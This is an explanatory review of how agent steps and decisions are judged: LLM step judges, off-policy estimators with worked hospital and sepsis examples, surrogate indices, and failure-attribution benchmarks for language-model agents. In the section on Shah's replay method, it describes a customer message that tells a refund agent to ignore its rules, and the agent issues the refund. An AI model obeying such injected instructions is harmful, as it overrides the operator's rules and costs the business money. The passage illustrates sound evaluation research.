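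Much of that accuracy disappears when the judge has to label every step. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CUAStepBench, which has 5,634 labelled steps from 278 runs in 177 applications. They picked runs whose success was hard to determine from the screenshots. Only about 500 of the steps are errors, so a judge that labelled every step correct would be 91% accurate. The paper therefore reports precision, recall and F1 (their harmonic mean) for the errors.

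| Method | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 |
| Shang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6% | 57.2% | 39.9 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9 |

The best of these judges finds fewer than half of the errors, and more than half of its alarms are false. Shang and colleagues' method finds more, catching 290 errors, but it also raises about 650 false alarms.

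Much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from how often errors occur. On *CUARewardBench*, where nearly half of the steps are bad, Shang and colleagues' method flags 73.9% of the bad steps and 12.2% of the good ones, so 84% of the steps it flags are bad. If only 9% of the steps were bad and those two rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 37%. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on runs with a realistic proportion of errors before trusting the steps it flags.

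Nobody knows how often people would match CUAStepBench's step labels. One annotator checked every label twice, a language model then flagged 51 as suspicious, and two people reviewed those. Wan and colleagues had an independent expert judge whether each run succeeded, but not the individual steps. Even for whole runs, the expert matched the final labels just 80.9% of the time.

Too many screenshots can also make a judge less accurate. Wan and colleagues used runs whose success could be determined from a single screenshot, which they always included. As they added other screenshots from the same run, one judge's F1 for judging the run's success fell from 68 to 61. Adding the same number of meaningless images didn't reduce it, so the likely cause is competing detail rather than length. SeekJudge therefore turns the run into a written timeline and inspects individual screenshots only when needed.

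An evaluator can also let the judge abstain. The Youtu-Agent Team combined three judges and accepted a label only when all three agreed. The accepted labels were correct for 81.7% of the steps labelled good and 85.1% of those labelled bad. But the judges agreed on only about 45% of all steps and correctly identified just 24.4% of the bad ones. Leaving so many steps unlabelled may be acceptable when selecting training data, because the developer can collect more runs. The method is much less useful for supervising an agent at work, because someone still has to judge the other 55%.

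Some steps can't be judged from screenshots. In one task, an agent compressed an image to less than 600 KB, as required, but no screenshot showed the file size. A short script that reads it would confirm that the agent met the limit.

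## Judging decisions from logged data and early indicators

To evaluate a program that chooses doses, a hospital can use records of patients its doctors have already treated. It can't rerun a patient's treatment to score a dose, and it shouldn't let an untested program choose doses to see how many patients recover. Recommender systems, which choose films or products to show to users, raise the same problem with less at stake. As *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2021) notes, trying a new system on real users takes time and money and may fail, so developers use the logs of an earlier system.

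Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of the policy being judged, called the target policy, from runs produced by another policy, called the logging policy. An evaluator can also score a single step this way, by comparing two target policies that differ only in that step.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a hospital's doctors decide twice, a day apart, whether to give a patient a drug. They give it with probability 0.2 each time, and 35 of 100 patients recover. A learned policy would give it with probability 0.8 each time. Importance sampling estimates how many patients would recover under the learned policy as follows:

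1. For each decision in a run, divide the target policy's probability of making it by the logging policy's. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a dose and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for waiting.
2. Multiply the ratios in the run to get its weight.
3. Multiply each outcome by the weight of its run, and average over all runs.

| Decisions | Patients | Recovered | Weight | Recovered × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, dose | 4 | 3 | 16 | 48 |
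| Dose, wait | 16 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Wait, dose | 16 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Wait, wait | 64 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 65, so an estimated 65% of patients would recover. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the drug works. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the patient's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio.

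The estimate depends almost entirely on four patients. If one more of them had failed to recover, the estimate would have been 49%. If eight patients had happened to get both doses and seven of them had recovered, those seven alone would have contributed 112, pushing the estimated recovery rate above 100%. Weighted importance sampling prevents such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This introduces some bias, but Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) found in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that it tends to be more accurate in practice.

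Longer runs make the problem much worse. The effective sample size, which is the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, roughly measures how much information is left in the data. In this example, each decision multiplies the average squared weight by 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25. After two decisions the average is 10.6, so the 100 patients provide about as much information as nine patients treated under the learned policy. After ten decisions it is about 131,000, so the hospital would need about 131,000 records to learn as much as it would from one patient treated under the learned policy. A patient who got all ten doses would have a weight of over a million, and only about one patient in ten million would get all ten.

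Judging one decision is much easier if the doctors make all the others as before, because every other ratio is then 1. Of the 20 patients who got the first dose, 11 recovered (55%), and of the 80 who didn't, 24 recovered (30%). The first dose therefore raised the chance of recovery by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 12 points. This estimate applies when the doctors continue the treatment, and the dose's value may differ when the learned policy continues it instead.

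### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation trains a network to predict the action values of the target policy. Like many critics, it learns from its own estimates for the next state, but it predicts values for a policy that may never have run. The training target for each logged step is

r + Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where π is the target policy and the sum runs over every step a′ that it might take next. The log supplies the step taken and the state that followed, while the target policy supplies the probabilities of the next step. The evaluator starts with Q at zero everywhere, trains the network on these targets, recalculates the targets with the new network, and repeats.

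In the hospital example, two rounds are enough. The first round gives the recovery rates after the second decision, which are 0.75 after two doses, 0.50 after one and 0.25 after none. The second round averages them, weighted by the learned policy's probabilities. After a first dose, the chance of recovery is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70, and after waiting it is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. The value of the whole policy is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65, as before.

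These numbers are also step scores. The first dose is worth 0.25 more than waiting. Its advantage is only 0.70 − 0.65 = +0.05 because the learned policy already gives the dose most of the time.

The 0.75 still comes from only four patients. A network can improve the estimate by generalising from all 100 patients if it learns that each dose adds about 0.25 whatever happened on the other day. This helps if the pattern is real. But if two doses together were toxic, the four patients who got both might have too little influence to correct the prediction.

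### The doubly robust estimator

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches for sequences of decisions. Their estimator starts with a network's predictions and uses the weighted logs to correct them. For each run it calculates

V(s₁) + Σ wₜ [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

and then averages over the runs. Here wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t, and the value after the final step is zero. The bracket compares what happened at a step with what the network predicted. If the network is exact, only luck remains in the bracket, and it averages zero. If the network is wrong but the ratios are right, the corrections remove its error on average. The name "doubly robust" refers to this: either the network or the ratios can be wrong.

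Suppose the network predicts a recovery rate of 0.95 after two doses instead of 0.75. Fitted Q evaluation would then estimate the policy's value at 0.78. Of the four patients who got both doses, three had outcomes 0.05 above the prediction and one had an outcome 0.95 below it, for a total of −0.80. Multiplying this total by the weight of 16 and dividing by 100 patients gives a correction of −0.13, which brings the estimate back to 0.65.

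The corrections still use large weights, so they're noisy. With 100 patients in this example, importance sampling has a standard error of 0.27. The doubly robust estimator reduces it to 0.14 if the network is exact. A trial that gave 100 patients the learned policy would have a standard error of 0.05.

### What the logs must contain

All three estimators need logs that cover the decisions being evaluated. If the target policy might take a step in some state, the logging policy must have had some chance of taking it there. If the doctors never gave a certain dose to patients with kidney failure, the records can't show how that dose would have affected them. A network will still output an estimate for that dose, based on other patients or other doses. Voloshin and colleagues note that evaluators often can't verify coverage in practice.

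The logs must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose doctors can see that half of their patients are severely ill, but nobody records it. A drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Got the drug | Recovered | No drug | Recovered |
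|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 severe cases | 40 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| 50 mild cases | 10 | 9 | 40 | 32 |
| All patients | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |

The evaluator sees only the last row, where the drug seems to reduce recovery by 20 percentage points even though it helps everyone. More records would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Unrecorded information can't bias the evaluation if a program made the logged decisions using only the recorded state and random draws. The evaluator can then also use the program's exact probabilities, if someone saved them. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* that these probabilities are often unavailable, for example when a system mixes learned models with hand-written business rules. The evaluator then has to estimate them from the logs, and bad estimates can make importance sampling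 and doubly robust methods less accurate than fitted Q evaluation. If a program always makes the same choice in a given state, its logs don't show what happens after any other choice in that state.

### How accurate the estimators are

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, where they could run the target policy 10,000 times to find its true value. No method was consistently best. The most reliable one, which combines fitted Q evaluation with a version of the doubly robust estimator, came within 10% of the best method's performance in only 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 23.7% and the best form of importance sampling in 4.7%.

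The difference between the logging policy and the target policy could matter more than the length of the run. When runs were short and the policies similar, lengthening the runs made the estimates about ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. In a racing game with 1,000 steps per run, none of the methods that predict values directly clearly beat an average of the logged returns, which doesn't depend on the target policy.

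Fu and colleagues tested whether estimators can rank policies, since a developer often only wants to know which one to choose. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The correlation was 0.69 on robot-control tasks with varied logs and target policies trained on those same logs, but 0.25 on tasks with narrower logs and less similar policies. When fitted Q evaluation did badly on the easier tasks, it greatly overestimated poor policies, the most dangerous kind of error when deciding what to release.

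Language-model agents are harder still to evaluate this way, because a message can contain hundreds of tokens, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities. If the target model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the logging model does, the ratio for a 200-token message is about 17,000. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured weights spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four benchmarks, including online shopping and questions that need several lookups.

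Liu and colleagues propose ADWM, which trains a model of the environment on the logs and lets the target agent act inside it. The agent chooses an action, the model generates the next observation, and a separate component predicts the reward. The model generates a compact numerical version of the whole observation at once, because errors in word-by-word generation can build up within a single observation. They compared how well ADWM and older estimators ranked agents in six tests.

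| Estimator | Average rank correlation | Worst of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Liu and colleagues gave ordinary importance sampling the logging model's exact token probabilities, but it still usually ranked worse agents above better ones. The score for weighted importance sampling overstates how well it ranked the agents, because some of its positive correlations came from ties created when the computer rounded tiny weights to zero.

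The evidence for ADWM is promising but limited. Five of the six tests ranked only five agents, and in one of them the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to +1.00. These agents were copies of a single agent, altered to take random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Telling an agent from a copy that acts randomly half the time is much easier than choosing between two competent agents. The tests also don't show whether ADWM can score a single step.

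### Treating sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They must keep adjusting the doses long before they know whether the patient will survive. The AI Clinician, a program, learned a treatment policy for sepsis from intensive-care data. The original paper's title describes the treatment strategies it learns as optimal, and a published reply rephrased that title as a question. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), a paper on involving clinicians in the design of such studies, cites both.

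Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how hard such a claim is to support. They trained a policy of their own on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The policy always made the same choice in the same state, so a patient's weight was zero if the doctors had departed from it even once. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

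With so few patients, the estimators gave contradictory or absurd results. Weighted importance sampling gave the highest estimate for a policy of never treating anyone. The only patients who matched that policy were those the doctors had left untreated, and they had mostly been less ill. A doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors, but this advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling. A model fitted to the records predicted that nobody would die under the learned policy, although 21% of the patients in the data had died.

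Gottesman and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut for judging a policy, which plots mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. For their learned policy, mortality was lowest where the two doses matched, as one would expect if its advice were good, but they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most of the policies' recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the curves mainly showed how ill the patients were.

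The advice for individual patients was also unstable. To simplify the records, the researchers sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. The evaluation of a single dose can therefore depend on the random starting point used for clustering.

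Gottesman and colleagues recommend judging only decisions that doctors have made often enough, and preferring policies close to current practice. They also advise evaluators to check how many patients contribute to an estimate. These limits rule out finding a radically new treatment in old records, but an evaluator can still compare choices on which doctors already differ.

### The surrogate index

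Sepsis patients survive or die within weeks, but the result of a job-training programme may take a decade to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early indicators, such as employment in the first year, into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who got the training and everyone's early indicators, but not the long-term outcome. The second records early indicators and long-term outcomes for other people, but not whether they got any training.

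The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome Y in the second dataset for people with early indicators S and background characteristics X:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The evaluator applies this formula to everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups:

effect = E[index(S, X) | training] − E[index(S, X) | no training]

This comparison works if the experiment assigned training at random. Otherwise, the evaluator has to adjust for background characteristics. Suppose that smaller classes raise pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in older data, each extra point goes with a rise in the graduation rate of 0.5 percentage points for mathematics and 0.3 for reading, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

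The index does the same job as a value function whose state is the early indicators and background. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) builds on this connection, using reinforcement learning methods to predict effects beyond the end of an experiment.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once the evaluator knows a person's early indicators and background, knowing whether that person got the training doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. It fails if the training affects the outcome in a way the indicators don't capture, such as by building confidence that improves the outcome only years later. More indicators make the assumption more plausible. The relationship between indicators and outcome must also be the same in both datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't test these assumptions with the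 two datasets alone.

Surrogacy can fail even if the decision affects the long-term outcome only through the indicators. People with a lot of free time may use an app heavily both this week and next year. An index trained on their data will attribute too much of next year's use to this week's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden factors like free time can lead to overestimates of long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also tries to correct for such factors.

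Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results from four locations. They hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside and hid who had received the training in the other three locations. They then used employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first six quarters to predict the long-term effect in Riverside. The predictions came close to the real effect. For average employment rates, the standard errors were also 35% smaller than those of estimates using the full nine years of outcomes, an improvement that would otherwise take about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out later life events unrelated to the training.

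The result is strong, but it comes from one programme in one state. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that evaluators of similar programmes can reuse them.

### When the indicator improves and the outcome gets worse

The surrogate paradox occurs when a decision improves an early indicator but makes the long-term outcome worse. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks to predict purchases. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that in data from informative advertisements, 10% of the people who click later buy the product, compared with 1% of those who don't. An informative advertisement gets clicks from 5% of viewers, so the predicted purchase rate is

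0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

A misleading advertisement gets clicks from 20% of viewers, and the same formula predicts

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%

But the people who click on it soon see that it misled them, and only 0.5% of them buy anything. The real purchase rate is

0.20 × 0.5% + 0.80 × 1% = 0.9%

The index predicts that purchases will nearly double, but they fall by more than a third. Adding time spent on the website as a second indicator could fix this. If people in the older data who clicked and left at once also bought 0.5% of the time, the index would correctly predict 0.9% for the misleading advertisement.

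*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from its ranking program for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. The pattern was reversed at YouTube when it ranked trashy and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

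Such reversals seem to be rare. Most of the 26 experts at a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, didn't consider reversals a common problem. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. This is weaker evidence if most of the changes had no clear effect at either point. Two months is also a short time compared with nine years. The reversals were concentrated in a few areas, such as content quality, pricing and aggressive efforts to make money from game players.

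The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year. Such changes matter less to an evaluator who only needs to choose between two options than to one who has to weigh a benefit against its drawbacks.

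The experts also found that a complicated index rarely predicts a long-term outcome much better than an early measurement of the same outcome, such as this week's use as a predictor of use in six months. They preferred simple indicators partly because decision-makers want to know why a score changed. When platforms build an index, the experts recommend learning it from past experiments rather than from ordinary user data. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, methods based on ordinary data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects and sometimes got the direction wrong.

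An index can also stop predicting the later outcome once people use it to choose decisions. One expert gave the example of a platform where, in past experiments, use on day 7 had predicted use on day 60. A team could raise use on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, without making anyone more likely to stay. Permanent changes are also hard to judge because they continue to affect users after the early measurements end.

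The experts agreed that a platform can't validate an index without running some long experiments, and that even a few are very useful. But platforms usually stop clearly harmful changes early, so they have fewer long-term results for bad decisions than for good ones.

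## Finding the step that decided a run

When a run fails, its developer usually wants to know which step to fix. A common answer is the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the actual run with a hypothetical corrected one.

The definition leaves open what happens after the corrected step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assume that the later steps become correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any solvable task decisive, even a harmless one, because a run with no mistakes from that point on will succeed. Other methods correct one step and let the same agent continue. Which step counts as decisive then depends on the agent, since correcting a mistake won't help if the agent repeats it two steps later.

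### When two steps qualify, or none

Suppose a shop owes a customer €100. The agent copies the amount as €10, skips a check that would have caught the error, and sends €10. Correcting either mistake would have made the run succeed. The copying error counts as the deciding step because it is the earliest one whose correction would have done so.

In another run, the agent miscopies both the amount and the account number, and nothing checks them. Correcting only one still leaves the refund wrong, so neither step qualifies as the one that decided the run.

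| Mistakes left in the run | Wrong amount and skipped check | Wrong amount and wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the wrong amount | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only the other mistake | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the responsibility in such cases. The evaluator starts with every mistake corrected, then puts the mistakes back one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of step i is

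φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of mistakes already put back and v(S) is the probability of failure with those mistakes in the run. In the left-hand case, the run fails when the second mistake goes back in. Each mistake is second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. In the right-hand case, the run fails as soon as one mistake goes back in, and each again gets 0.5. The equal scores hide a practical difference: one correction is enough in the left-hand case, but the right-hand case needs two.

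Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimates Shapley values by running the agent again. Shah has the agent choose a step afresh, because correcting the step would require someone to know the right action. One test used an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact Shapley values total 0.91, which implies that each of these two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when chosen afresh. Restoring one bad step therefore raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and restoring the other as well raises it from 0.30 to 1. Each step's exact Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.455. Shah's method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for the irrelevant one.

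A 50-step run has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of steps, so the method samples random orders instead of trying them all. Some sets also create runs that the agent would never produce. For example, the agent's fresh choice at step 1 might be to open a different customer's order, and the method would then force it to issue the original refund at step 2.

### The last point at which the run could be saved

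Shah also proposes a simpler method for single steps. It keeps the steps before step k, lets the agent choose step k again and continue, repeats this several times, and counts the failures. This is the same as estimating the value of the state before step k.

When the agent continues a run from before a given step, it makes that choice and all the later ones again, so a step that makes no difference can look important. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and the agent gets it wrong 30% of the time. In a run that failed, continuations from before step 1 or step 2 fail 30% of the time, and continuations from before step 3 always fail. Step 1 therefore looks as important as step 2. Shah's rule selects the latest step at which a fresh choice still measurably reduces the failure rate, which is step 2 in this example.

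This rule can distinguish a harmful decision from the action that carries it out. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent had already decided to issue it, so the rule selects the decision.

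The word "measurably" makes the answer depend on the number of continuations. If a state still has a 5% chance of success, 20 continuations produce one success on average, which is too few to rule out chance. With 200 continuations, the average rises to ten, and the rule may select a later step. An evaluator can avoid this by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as 20 percentage points. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on artificial processes with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is uncertain.

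### Hindsight credit assignment

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, scores a step by asking how much likelier the action was, given the outcome that followed. When the only reward is 1 for success at the end, Bayes' rule gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) × h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

Here h is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the run later succeeded. In the original refund run, the agent queries the order database half the time, and the value before the query is 0.60. If 58.3% of the successful runs from that state include the query, h is 0.583 and the ratio is 0.583/0.50 = 1.17. The action value of the query is then 0.60 × 1.17 = 0.70, the same as before. The general method also handles rewards during the run and trains a separate model to estimate h.

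*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to language models in a training method called HCAPO. To estimate h without training a separate model, HCAPO adds the successful final state to the agent's prompt and measures how probable each of the agent's steps becomes.

HCAPO also replaces the denominator, π(a | s), with the average hindsight probability of all the steps in the run, because Tan and colleagues consider π(a | s) intractable when an agent can write so many different messages. This changes what the ratio measures. Suppose a run consists of a routine login and a crucial search. The login has a probability of 0.95 with or without conditioning on the outcome, while conditioning on the outcome raises the probability of the search from 0.30 to 0.60. The true ratios are 1 for the login and 2 for the search. Dividing by the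 run's average of 0.775 gives 1.23 for the login and 0.77 for the search, so the routine step gets more credit than the crucial one.

The method still improved training when Tan and colleagues added its scores to GRPO, which otherwise gives every step of a run the same credit. A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on simulated household tasks and from 66.1% to 73.8% on online shopping. The trained agent needed about 5.8 steps per shopping task instead of 7.8. The advantage over existing step-level methods is small, however. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, reached 90.8% and 72.8%. Better training results are also only indirect evidence that the scores identify the crucial steps.

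### Asking a model to read the transcript

Most research on failed language-model agents uses a second model to read the transcript and identify the decisive step, which requires no replay. The best-known benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues built from 184 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. Oh and colleagues used it to test progress advantage as a way to locate errors.

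Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. Many runs contained mistakes by several agents, and the experts had to decide which was the most serious.

GPT-4o was prompted in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it chooses which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half. The table gives the results when the prompt didn't include the right answer to the task. The short runs have at most 10 steps, and the long ones have up to 130.

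| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

On short runs, all three methods found the right step less often than a random guess would. Showing the model the right answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.5%. On the longest runs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy. They were more useful for summarising many failures at once. On the long runs, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

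Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of short runs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of long ones. Judging by the percentages, the study probably used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the second figure would have a standard error of about nine points. Opus 5 scored 50.8% on short runs and 35.7% on long ones in this study, but only 42.4% and 25.9% with step-by-step prompting in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

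Giving the model a structured account of the run also helps. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which divides a run into subtasks and has a model describe what each one should have achieved. CHIEF works backwards from the failure to find the subtasks that fell short. It then follows the data between steps to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on, and ignores errors that later steps corrected. It found the right step in 52.0% of short runs and 29.3% of long ones. *Adaptive Influence Graphs* reports 55.2% on short runs and 29.3% on long ones for its own method.

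### Injected errors

Who&When Pro, released in 2026, avoids the experts' uncertainty about which step caused a failure by introducing the errors deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark starts with successful runs, inserts an error at a chosen step, and keeps only the runs that then fail. It contains 12,326 failed runs, far more than its predecessor, and covers 18 kinds of error.

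The labels have a causal basis because the benchmark's builders know which step they changed. But if the agent is unreliable, a changed outcome is weaker evidence that the step caused it. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time would also fail after one in five harmless changes.

Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps with one another. The audit also found that on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on the inserted errors. It did worse on the natural ones, which matter more to a developer.

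### The last-step shortcut

A predictor can score well without reading the run if the labelled steps tend to be in the same position. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a collection of runs by customer-service agents for airlines and shops. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in these runs.

Naagarajan and Streif define a decisive step as the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. They looked for one in every failed run by applying the correct actions after each point. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the other 89%, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, so by convention the label marks the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. For the failures with a confirmed decisive step, always naming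 the last step did little better than chance.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method's accuracy exceeds that of the best simple rule, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. If a method is right 70% of the time and the last-step rule is right 67% of the time, the reported margin is 3 points. They choose the rule on half of the runs and test it on the other half, to avoid inflating its accuracy by choosing it on the test data. When they applied this correction to five benchmarks, the methods they tested had no advantage over the simple rule on failures where agents gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other sets of runs.

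The shortcut also complicates another result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on language models' internal activations to recognise the decisive step. For a 7-billion-parameter model on short runs, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. But a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels can also learn where those labels usually fall, and they didn't compare it with a rule based only on position.

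### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replaces labels with a test. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step, and proposes one action to take there instead. The evaluator restores the state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue by itself. The diagnosis is good if the agent now succeeds.

The worker might also succeed simply because it gets a second try. Canale and Soulis therefore run a placebo, in which they restore the same state, repeat the worker's original action, and let it continue. The score is

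causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Each rate comes from five continuations. For the placebo, the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the original action, and the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time. If the placebo rate were not subtracted, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have scored 27.7 points.

The runs take place in a simulated back office of an online shop, where the worker refunds late deliveries, handles product recalls or records damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as outdated policies, customers with the same name, and information that appears only in a photograph. A program checks the final refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails. The evaluator repeats every earlier action and confirms that each result matches the original byte for byte, to guard against restoration faults like those Pakhomov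 and Nijkamp found.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that were hard for the worker to avoid. The worker had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. It also had to fail at least four of five continuations in which it repeated its own first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps.

The proposed repair has to change the situation, for example by issuing the right refund or opening a document that the worker had skipped. The evaluator discards or shortens free text in the new action, so the model that proposes the repair can't simply give the worker instructions.

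In one run, the worker had to calculate compensation for late deliveries and email the customer, but the email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 tested models replaced the email near the end of the run. The worker then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one when it sent its own email, so these repairs scored +60 or +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The worker then succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three when it issued its original refund, so this repair scored −60 points. With five continuations each with and without the repair, the standard error of the difference can reach 32 points, so scores for single runs are rough.

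### Results after the fact

Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair of the 13 models across all 62 failures, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking.

Other choices in the test could change a model's score by as much as the gaps between models. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4 when it could reason for longer, and the other Claude models were also tested below their highest reasoning setting. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

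Always choosing the last step worked less well here than choosing freely. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, but +28.1 when it had to choose the last one. The last step was the models' most common choice for only 21% of the runs. When models chose it freely, the worker succeeded 90% of the time, but most of these runs lacked one final action.

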